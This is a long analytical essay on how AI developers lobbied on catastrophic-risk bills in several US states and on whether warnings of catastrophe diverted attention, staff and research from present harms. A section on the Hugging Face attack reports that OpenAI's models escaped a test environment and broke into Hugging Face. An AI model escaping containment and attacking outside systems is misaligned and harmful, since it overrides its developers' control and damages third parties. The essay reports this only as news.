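
Late amendments delayed the outside audits until 2028 and made clear that the bill created no civil liability. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, reports that the amendments drew on requests from the state's emergency agency, the non-profit Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but does not say who asked for which change. The final law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, lets only the attorney general sue for its main penalties. It leaves every existing legal remedy in place, so a victim of a catastrophe can still sue for negligence, which SB 3444 would have prevented.

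The penalties are small. The maximum fine is $3 million, which Anthropic takes in roughly every 24 minutes at its August 2026 revenue rate of about $65 billion a year. That fine is about 0.3% of the smallest property loss that the law counts as catastrophic. After the House passed the bill unanimously, Anthropic told Governing that the bill "takes the safety practices leading labs already follow voluntarily" and applies them to everyone.

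The audit requirement was the costly part, and other companies objected to it most loudly. TechNet, an association of technology executives, complained that no national auditing standards existed. The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said that audits would drain the resources of start-ups with no lawyers on staff. The $500 million revenue threshold exempts such start-ups, but the network's director, Jeremy Kudon, told legislators that as AI grows, that amount "is actually not that much money". If he is right, the exemption will protect fewer of OpenAI's and Anthropic's challengers every year, and the claim that the two companies support regulation to keep out competitors will become more plausible than it was in 2026.

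### Congress, DNA suppliers and campaign money

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they would prefer one federal law to fifty state laws, but they have disagreed about what should happen in the meantime. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt developers from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. That June Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress was considering, and asked for a federal disclosure standard first. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. A bill Anthropic had drafted by October 2026 would have overridden significant parts of state law, so the two companies' positions are now closer.

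The choice matters a great deal for present harms, because states have written most of the American rules on discrimination, deepfakes and chatbots for children. In May 2026, Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported that Representative Jay Obernolte was offering compulsory disclosure by AI developers in exchange for a moratorium on state AI laws. As the deflection argument describes, such a bargain could have developers accept a light federal duty about catastrophe while states lose the power to regulate the harm AI products already do. But the offer came from a legislator, and no company is known to have warned about pandemics to obtain it.

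Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has described a similar exchange over lawsuits. In *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*, a news article reposted by the California State Senate, he calls a federal standard that would shield developers from most legal liability the industry's "lowest-hanging fruit". By June 2026, though, present harms had become part of the bargaining in Washington. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reports that federal negotiators were discussing a package that could include the Kids Online Safety Act and a bill on digital likenesses.

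In a letter to Congress that same month, the signatories asked for regulation of the companies that make DNA to order. Such a law could require suppliers to check who is buying and whether a sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen. Anyone who fears an engineered virus would have good reason to support this, since an attacker needs physical material as well as advice. An AI developer could also support it comfortably, because another industry would do the work and bear the liability. An executive would be glad to sign out of either fear or self-interest, so the letter is almost no help in choosing between the influence and strategy accounts.

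The industry's political spending doesn't fit neatly with either version of the strategy account. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, Tolomia reports, but that total covers every subject they lobbied on. Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen had called AI executives bootleggers, had contributed $115.5 million to the 2026 midterm elections by May, more than any other donor. Much of that money went to Leading the Future, a political group that chose the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target.

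The industry's biggest political fund, Leading the Future, attacks politicians who repeat talk of catastrophe, so such talk is not a tool of the whole industry. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action. OpenAI's position is less clear. Its president, Greg Brockman, gave money to Leading the Future, while the company supported some of the laws that the group's allies opposed. In May 2026 OpenAI publicly distanced itself from Leading the Future. The group's advocacy arm then endorsed SB 315, but only after the bill had passed.

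### After the Hugging Face attack

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had lobbied against the year before. A month before the request, its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI wanted the state to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to protect those models with stronger cybersecurity (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

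OpenAI said that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposed rules, if they eventually applied to smaller developers, could form a "moat" around established ones. He added that the protections might also be necessary.

All three accounts can explain the request. OpenAI's models had just done what the company had warned of in its frameworks since 2023, which fits the capability account. Staff who had feared this for years would have had a stronger case inside the company. OpenAI had also begun paying for expensive safeguards that some competitors lacked, and it had a reputation to repair. The timing slightly favours the capability account, because OpenAI had the same founders and competitors in 2025 but resisted a milder law.

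California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A developer that predicts a disaster risks this kind of claim, and OpenAI had been testing its models for hacking skills since 2023. A liability shield like the one in SB 3444 might not have helped OpenAI, since it covered only incidents with at least 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

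### Lawsuits and rules on present harms

Lawsuits over present harms have cost developers much more than any law on catastrophe. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his conversations with ChatGPT. In June 2026 OpenAI was sued over another teenager's fatal overdose and was also sued by the state of Florida, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026).

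The deflection argument would be much stronger if developers had answered these claims by pointing to catastrophe, but their known defences are more ordinary. On copyright, they argue that training is fair use, and OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that America would lose the AI race to China without fair use. xAI sued Colorado, arguing that the state's AI discrimination law was unconstitutional, and the Justice Department took xAI's side. The trade group NetChoice objected to SB 316, a bill on AI companions and children, because it would impose compliance costs and require companies to collect more personal data to identify minors. Technology and business groups also opposed a New York bill on chatbots that discuss mental health with minors, but Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that it passed the Assembly unanimously.

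When investigators looked into ChatGPT's part in an April 2025 shooting, OpenAI replied that the model had given only factual answers that were available from public sources, Faegre Drinker (2026) reports. This defence uses the reasoning behind uplift, an idea from the debate on catastrophic risk. SB 315 follows the same reasoning, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form. The exception makes sense for a law about weapons, but it works less well for a distressed user, who may be harmed by how a chatbot talks rather than by any secret information it reveals.

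By 2026 OpenAI was also supporting some rules on present harms. It endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act in May, and in August OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom that it "strongly supports" SB 1119, a California bill on companion chatbots and children. The company was facing lawsuits over teenagers' deaths by then, so pressure may explain much of its support. Even so, supporting these bills conflicts with a plan to keep legislators away from present harms.

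OpenAI came closer than any other developer to ranking catastrophe above present harms in front of legislators when it backed two Illinois bills. It praised SB 3444 for its focus on "what matters most", and later supported SB 315 as part of a national standard for the most capable models and the worst potential harms. In both cases it was describing the scope of a bill it liked, and it did not tell legislators not to legislate on children or copyright because pandemics were more important.

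### A preference for disclosure

These cases are still consistent with a narrower version of the strategy account. Developers have accepted duties to publish, test and report more readily than duties to compensate anyone. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the laws passed in California, New York and Illinois all cover only the most severe harms, leave enforcement mainly to the state attorney general and give victims no new right to sue. SB 1047, the one earlier bill with stronger liability provisions, met the fiercest opposition and failed.

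Legislators chose those terms too, often because nothing stronger would have passed. Most industries would rather file reports than pay damages, so this preference is little help in explaining why AI developers began to warn of catastrophe. Anthropic is a partial exception. In 2024 it asked for companies to be held liable after a disaster, and in 2026 it opposed the liability shield. Where the table lists two accounts for a position, a company would be about as likely to take that position under either.

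| Company | Bill | Position | Account it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | EU AI Act, 2022–2023 | Against classing general-purpose models as high-risk | Strategy |
| OpenAI, Google | SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Strategy (deflection version only) |
| Meta | SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | None: its chief scientist had dismissed the danger |
| Anthropic | SB 1047, 2024 | Sought changes, then gave guarded approval | Influence |
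| xAI | SB 1047, 2024 | Musk supported it | Influence |
| OpenAI | SB 53, 2025 | Lobbied against it and asked for exemptions | Strategy |
| Anthropic | SB 53, 2025 | Supported | Influence or strategy |
| OpenAI | SB 3444, 2026 | Supported, then disavowed the shield | Strategy (but not as a distraction from present harms) |
| Anthropic | SB 3444, 2026 | Opposed | Influence |
| Anthropic | SB 3261, 2026 | Supported | Influence or strategy |
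| OpenAI, Anthropic | SB 315, 2026 | Supported | Any of the three |
| OpenAI | Stronger SB 53, 2026 | Requested | Capability, narrowly |
| OpenAI | SB 1119, 2026 | Supported | None: counts against deflection |
| xAI | Colorado's AI law, 2026 | Sued to block it | None: catastrophe played no part |

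## Does talk of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

AI developers seldom brought up catastrophe when they fought lawsuits and bills over present harms. Their warnings could still have helped them if worrying about extinction left people with less attention for biased hiring software or injured teenagers. The deflection version of the strategy account depends on this being possible. In 2023, people on both sides of the question answered it confidently with hardly any data.

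### The distraction argument

The best-known complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms is *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in Nature. It argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build one, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that the idea lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the journal that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

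Both objections are serious, but neither is quite the one in the title. A race between countries would weaken rules on biological weapons as well as rules on bias, and people can be excluded from a debate even when its subject stays the same.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the complaint, as Nature and others had made it, into a formal argument:

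1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - Political leaders focus their bills on possible future AI.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
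3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. His affiliation is a reason to check the paper's examples as well as its logic.

They have the stronger argument on investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT can explain both the funding and the alarm. Investors could also fund work on both present and future harms.

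They accept that executives are prominent in AI policy, and that those who push for self-regulation could distract from present harms. But executives dominate policy debates in other industries too. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) offers some support for this. It examined six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Two of the hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, so the industry did not need talk of extinction to be invited to testify.

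Their case against the claim about framing is weaker. They point out that in 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and that Google took the feature offline. But a company will usually withdraw a product that embarrasses it, whatever it tells legislators. They also cite whistleblowers who alleged that OpenAI's employment agreements stopped staff from warning regulators about safety risks. If this is true, OpenAI wanted less talk of danger from its staff, though it might still have welcomed such talk from its chief executive.

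Their evidence on legislation is out of date. They noted that Governor Newsom had signed several California bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that deal only with catastrophic risk.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum because people who start to worry about one danger from AI may look harder at the others. They concede that "some" distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about bias might want a developer to spend money on removing prejudice from its training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that money wasted.

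### An early check

Swoboda and colleagues relied on Erich Grunewald for evidence that attention to present harms had held up. Grunewald, who works on AI governance, looked for signs of distraction in late 2023. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, which it should have neglected if fear of extinction had crowded out other concerns. Members of Congress had also introduced bills that year on deepfakes and workers' rights.

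Grunewald then examined Google searches. Search interest in most of the critics and organisations that work on present harms was at least as high after the alarm of spring 2023 as before it. He also estimated how searches for each topic moved with searches about existential risk, controlling for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series normally varies), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for copyright fell by 0.3. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

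Donors also kept funding work on present harms. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021.

Grunewald admitted that each piece of evidence was weak. He was writing only months after the alarm began, and foundations can take that long to approve a grant. People search for "copyright" for many reasons unrelated to AI. A rise in attention to present harms doesn't rule out distraction, because attention might have risen further without the talk of extinction. Grunewald also places himself closer to the people who worry about existential risk than to their critics.

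### What alarming headlines did to readers

An experiment can deal with some of these problems because the researchers decide who reads what. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

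One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Another group read five about present harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Across the three experiments, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

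Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. But concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, the same headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms, by 0.18 points. Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

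In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11, which could easily have been due to chance. It would probably have detected a drop of 0.42 if the effect were real.

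Hoes had no obvious wish to defend the people who warn of extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a forum post that welcomed her result, complains that she announced it with a reference to "sci-fi doom".

Participants in the experiments read five headlines once, which is very different from following the news for three years. They also didn't have to choose between the two kinds of harm, since they could rate both a nine. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present ones.

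The public may never have paid much attention to extinction from AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the one-sentence statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people, those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and those about jobs and children did best. The researchers campaign for AI regulation and take existential risk seriously, so they are unlikely to have wanted this result.

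### Legislators have limited time

A person can always worry about one more thing, but legislative time, companies' safety budgets and summit agendas are limited. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argued in 2023 that institutions, like people, have finite attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's finding as evidence about individuals, but says it leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

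This is the best reply to the experiments, because a survey of the public can't show which bill a committee chair dropped. But the limit on a committee's time doesn't determine which subject gets less of it. Suppose a committee has 20 days of hearings a year and spends two of them on AI and pathogens. It may take those days from cryptocurrency or postal reform rather than from AI and discrimination. The chair may also become interested enough to add two more days on AI and spend them on deepfakes. The hearings Leach studied went roughly this way, opening with Sam Altman's testimony and later turning to journalism and elections.

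The clearest sign that talk of catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms comes from summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with bias and misinformation. But according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

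That emphasis lasted fifteen months, until policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in February 2025. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes the change with approval. Fifteen months is long enough to matter, particularly when governments are setting up new institutions, but a summit agenda does not bind any legislature.

### What legislators worked on in 2025 and 2026

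There is little direct evidence on whether talk of catastrophe pushed present harms off legislative agendas. The available studies count the topics of bills and reports, but none traces a proposal on present harms that was dropped in favor of catastrophic risk.

Catastrophe took up a small part of the agenda in American states. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) describes a University of Florida count of AI bills from 2025, in which more than half concerned five subjects: government's own use of AI, consumer protection, transparency and labelling, child safety, and biometrics, including deepfakes. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examines the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. Unfair discrimination appeared in 61% of the reports, while cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in about 16%. None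 discussed an AI system pursuing its own goals, a risk mentioned in 48% of the research papers used for comparison.

New laws followed the same pattern. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 159 state AI laws in 2025. Two of them, in California and New York, required safety frameworks from frontier developers. By July 1, 2026, states had enacted another 109 laws, including 14 on companion chatbots, the most common subject. The Illinois legislature had passed a frontier bill, but it was not yet law. These counts weight every law equally, though, and a bill that OpenAI and Anthropic both lobby on may take up far more of a legislature's time than one about chatbot warnings.

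Brennen reports a "near total collapse of broad algorithmic discrimination protection" in 2026, including in Colorado, where legislators greatly narrowed their 2024 law. Brennen thinks federal pressure helped shape that year's laws. In December 2025 President Trump had ordered a task force to challenge burdensome state AI laws, but named child safety among the subjects that the federal government should leave to the states. Legislators then passed many laws about children and chatbots. The threat of a federal lawsuit explains that pattern better than the idea that fear of a pandemic distracted legislators from discrimination.

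The federal record is less one-sided. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to sort 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026 by the risks they mention. The documents include laws, bills that never passed, executive orders and agency papers.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that set out measures in detail |
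|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 25 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Weapons and cyberattacks appear in more federal documents than discrimination does, but in fewer than privacy or fraud. Defence is a federal responsibility, so some of this emphasis would exist whatever AI executives said. The totals combine the years before and after 2023, so they can't show whether discrimination received less attention once the warnings began. Hung and colleagues also left out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, such as civil rights laws.

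Lack of time was probably not the main obstacle to laws on present harms in Congress. Arnold and Toner observed that by August 2024 members had introduced dozens of AI bills but made little progress with any of them, while industry lobbyists gained ground. They blamed this partly on people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms, who both wanted regulation but spent much of their effort attacking each other. Measures such as public records of AI incidents, independent audits and clear liability rules would have served both groups.

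### Failed distractions and intent

Even if the warnings diverted nobody's attention from present harms, some executives may have hoped they would, just as a company that advertises wants to sell its product whether or not anyone buys it.

The lack of a clear diversion of attention weakens Kayser-Bril's version of the strategy account more than a version in which executives planned the distraction. In Kayser-Bril's version, executives planned nothing and kept telling a story that worked, so the story had to bring them a benefit they could notice. If it didn't reduce the pressure over present harms, the benefit must have been something else, such as easier access to ministers. A deliberate plan required only that executives in 2023 expected the distraction to work, as the editors of Nature did.

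## Did companies move staff and research from present harms to frontier risks?

The public can worry about several dangers at once, but a company that hires a virologist has less money to hire someone who studies bias. Between late 2022 and early 2024, Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and Google closed or broke up responsible-AI teams, which work mainly on fairness, bias, privacy and other present harms. Around the same time, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind built up frontier-risk teams, which work mainly on dangerous capabilities, loss of control or catastrophic misuse. If companies cut the first kind of team to pay for the second, then work on catastrophic risks displaced work on present harms within those companies, even if public concern about present harms did not fall.

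| Date | Company and team | Main work | Change | Reported headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Meta, Responsible Innovation | Present harms | Closure | About two dozen |
| November 2022 | Twitter, machine-learning ethics | Present harms | Closure | About half a dozen confirmed losing their jobs |
| March 2023 | Microsoft, ethics and society | Present harms | Closure | About 30 in 2020, about 7 at the end |
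| March 2023 | Twitch (owned by Amazon), ethical AI | Present harms | Closure | Unknown |
| 2023 | Anthropic, Frontier Red Team | Frontier risks | Build-up | Unknown |
| July 2023 | OpenAI, Superalignment | Frontier risks | Creation | Unknown |
| October 2023 | OpenAI, Preparedness | Frontier risks | Creation | Unknown |
| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Present harms | Break-up | Unknown |
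| January 2024 | Google, Responsible Innovation | Present harms | Break-up | About 30 |
| February 2024 | Google DeepMind, AI Safety and Alignment | Frontier risks and some present harms | Creation, partly from existing teams | Unknown |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | Frontier risks | Closure | Unknown |
| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Frontier risks | Closure | Unknown |

Reliable headcounts for the frontier-risk teams are scarce, so the table shows when companies acted but not how many jobs each kind of work gained or lost.

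### What happened to the responsible-AI teams

Elon Musk bought Twitter, which was short of money, in October 2022 and dismissed almost half its staff within about a week. He said the company was losing over $4 million a day, The Quint reported. Gizmodo found about half a dozen members of the ethics team who said they had lost their jobs. Money may not have been the only reason. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) reports that the team knew Musk meant to close it and hurried to publish months of research before he took over. Musk also feared AI and signed the pause letter in March 2023. But Twitter was a social network, and he did not replace its ethicists with specialists in catastrophic risk.

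Microsoft's case is the best documented, because someone recorded a meeting. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the ethics and society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020, and that a reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to about seven. In the recorded meeting, which followed the reorganisation, John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI, told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". An employee asked him to reconsider, and he refused. He also said that the team would continue, but on March 6, 2023, he told the remaining members that Microsoft was eliminating it.

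Nobody mentions weapons or extinction in the exchanges that Platformer published. The team had been studying the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products. In a 2022 memo, it warned that Bing Image Creator could imitate artists' work from little more than their names, and it proposed blocking the names of living artists. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in several countries without blocking them, though the company said it had changed the tool to address the memo's concerns. A team like this could slow a launch, and Microsoft was trying to overtake Google in search, where it valued each percentage point of market share at $2 billion a year.

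Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that most of the roughly two dozen engineers and ethicists would get other roles, but that Meta did not guarantee everyone a job. Fourteen months later, Meta broke up a separate Responsible AI team and moved its members closer to its products. Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023) says that most joined the division that builds generative AI products and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta's first frontier safety framework came more than a year after that.

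Google's Responsible Innovation team checked whether internal projects followed the company's AI principles. In January 2024 Google moved 90% of the team's roughly 30 members to trust and safety, the department that fights abuse of Google's services, according to Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Nobody appears to have lost a job in the move. But The Star's *Google trims jobs in trust and safety* (2024) reports that within weeks Google was cutting jobs in that department. Google called the cuts part of a long-planned effort to save money. At the same time, it was asking other trust and safety staff to work weekends testing Gemini, which had produced historically inaccurate pictures.

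Microsoft, Meta and Google all said the work was continuing elsewhere. Microsoft told Bove that it still had "hundreds" of people working on AI ethics, including an Office of Responsible AI that writes company-wide rules. Meta spokesperson Jon Carvill said the reassigned staff would keep supporting responsible AI across the company, according to International Business Times' *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*. Google had said after earlier layoffs that it was still investing in its responsible-AI teams.

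A good argument for spreading ethicists across product teams is that they can object to a design before it is finished. But an ethicist who reports to the manager of a launch would struggle to delay it. A former member of Microsoft's team said that product staff would read the central office's principles and not know how to apply them, and that the team's job had been to help. Without a breakdown of what those hundreds of people did, outsiders cannot tell how much of that help continued.

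### What happened to the frontier-risk teams

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In October it set up another team, Preparedness, with the more immediate task of testing models for catastrophic risks, including whether they could help people carry out biological attacks or cyberattacks. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team did similar testing.

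Google DeepMind announced its AI Safety and Alignment organisation in February 2024, a month after Google broke up Responsible Innovation. Google DeepMind's AGI safety researchers wrote that August that their group had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, which nearly doubled its size. But TechCrunch reported that the new organisation's near-term work also covered present harms, including bad medical advice, threats to child safety and bias.

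OpenAI's teams fared worse. The company dissolved Superalignment in May 2024 after Sutskever and Leike resigned. It said it would spread the team's staff across its other research groups, and Microsoft and Meta had said much the same about their ethicists. Leike, who then joined Anthropic, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune reported that the team had never received the computing power it was promised. In October OpenAI also dissolved AGI Readiness when the team's head, Miles Brundage, left. That team had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI.

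OpenAI's Preparedness team survived, although the company moved the team's first head to other work in July 2024. It probably survived partly because OpenAI's framework made releases depend on test results, so someone had to run the tests. At Microsoft, too, the office that wrote the rules outlasted the advisory team. These few cases suggest that companies were less likely to cut a team if they needed its work before a launch, whichever harms it studied.

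### Did one kind of team replace the other?

Substitution would be clear if a company closed a responsible-AI team and used its money or staff for frontier risks. Google is the only company in the table that broke up a responsible-AI team and expanded a frontier-risk team within weeks. However, the Responsible Innovation staff went to trust and safety rather than to DeepMind. Google may have moved some of the money, but no public budget shows it.

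Elsewhere, the cuts and the hiring happened at different companies. Twitter, Twitch, Microsoft and Meta closed responsible-AI teams without announcing a comparable frontier-risk team. OpenAI and Anthropic built frontier-risk teams, but neither is known to have closed a responsible-AI team to do so. Few of the dismissed ethicists are likely to have moved into safety research, since the two fields overlap little. Of the conference papers Roytburg and Miller collected, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and only 609 about both.

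General layoffs explain some of the closures. A March 2023 Financial Times article, available as Creatori di Futuro's *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns*, put job losses in responsible AI "in the dozens", compared with tens of thousands across the technology industry. Companies also cut technical research. VentureBeat reported that the 11,000 people Meta laid off in November 2022 included an entire 50-person team that worked on machine-learning infrastructure. That team was larger than any ethics team in the table with a known headcount.

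But companies that were cutting costs evenly would not have closed whole ethics teams. Microsoft was laying off 10,000 people, a little under 5% of its workforce. At that rate, its 30-person ethics team would have lost one or two members, but Microsoft dispersed most of the team and then closed it. Executives must have thought the team was unusually easy to do without or unusually inconvenient.

Platformer offers two reasons why companies might have found teams working on present harms inconvenient. Such teams have to tell colleagues to stop or slow down, and they write down risks that an opposing lawyer may later find. The second reason is self-interested, since people were beginning to sue AI companies over present harms. Companies could have had this motive without believing in, or pretending to believe in, a catastrophe.

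Responsible-AI teams had also depended on outside pressure from the start. Duffy's *‘It’s an especially bad time’* traces many of them to the years after the 2016 US presidential election, when social media companies faced new scrutiny over misinformation and extremism. By the end of 2022, investors wanted lower costs, and executives were racing to compete with ChatGPT.

### What the companies published

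Research papers give a longer record than staff announcements. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Using keywords and an AI model, the researchers identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them from the companies. The model then sorted these papers into eight categories based on their titles and abstracts, with each paper assigned to one category.

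Company research on alignment and testing grew rapidly, while attention to bias declined. Strauss and colleagues conclude that only university researchers still give ethics and bias real attention. They also searched the whole collection of papers for topics that matter once a product is in use. The table gives some of the results, dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
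|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 6 | 16 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |

Across all subjects, the universities published about 2.3 papers for every company paper. They published more than six times as many as the companies on misinformation, but hardly more on hallucinations and coding errors. The numbers are small, but we would expect this pattern if companies favoured research that improves their products, since customers soon notice broken code but may never notice that someone else has used the same model to write spam.

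Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, pointing out that alignment and testing grew out of writing on existential risk. Counting papers can't separate the two causes. A technique's origin is also weak evidence of why a company pays for it today. For example, researchers who feared losing control of AI developed learning from human feedback, but it also made ChatGPT pleasant to use.

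*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* includes 80 company papers from January 2022 to July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 were about interpretability, and only nine were about testing models for dangerous properties, the category that includes biological and cyber capabilities. The study was limited to research on large-scale misuse and accidents, so it can't show whether work on bias declined.

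Some of the decline that Strauss and colleagues found may come from how papers were labelled. Each paper could go into only one category, and their definition of alignment included making a model harmless, so a paper on training a chatbot not to insult people could count as alignment rather than bias. They observe that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be dealt with before release. They also want companies to give outsiders access to data from products in use, so they had some reason to emphasise what company research leaves out.

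*Whose Safety?*, published in November 2026, sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences, covering the whole field rather than just the companies. It found that safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, overtaking ethics. Ethics also grew, from 318 papers to 1,213, and its share of all accepted papers rose from 4.6% to 6.0%, so safety did not grow by reducing ethics' share. At the main machine-learning and language conferences, however, ethics' share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025.

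Nor was the new safety research mostly about catastrophe. Of the 2,182 safety papers, just 28 dealt with the subjects closest to the companies' public warnings:

- **Scheming and deception:** 14 papers
- **Tests for dangerous capabilities:** 11 papers
- **Control** (limiting the damage from a model that may be working against its developers): 2 papers
- **Biological risk:** 1 paper

### Why papers undercount work on biosecurity

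That single paper does not show that companies did almost no work on biology, because companies describe their biology tests in preprints, industry reports and system cards. *Whose Safety?* excluded preprints and industry reports, and Strauss and colleagues left out system cards. The biology tests in OpenAI's November 2026 system card fill 16 pages, and neither method would count them.

Companies also have good reasons not to publish the details. A paper that explained which step in growing a virus a model had got right would be most useful to someone trying to make a weapon, which is why Anthropic withheld most of its 2023 findings. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* lists other reasons why safety research in general stays private. A result may help a competitor or a foreign government, or staff may not want to write it up. Much of the biology work also came from contractors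 such as Gryphon, whose job was to test models rather than write conference papers.

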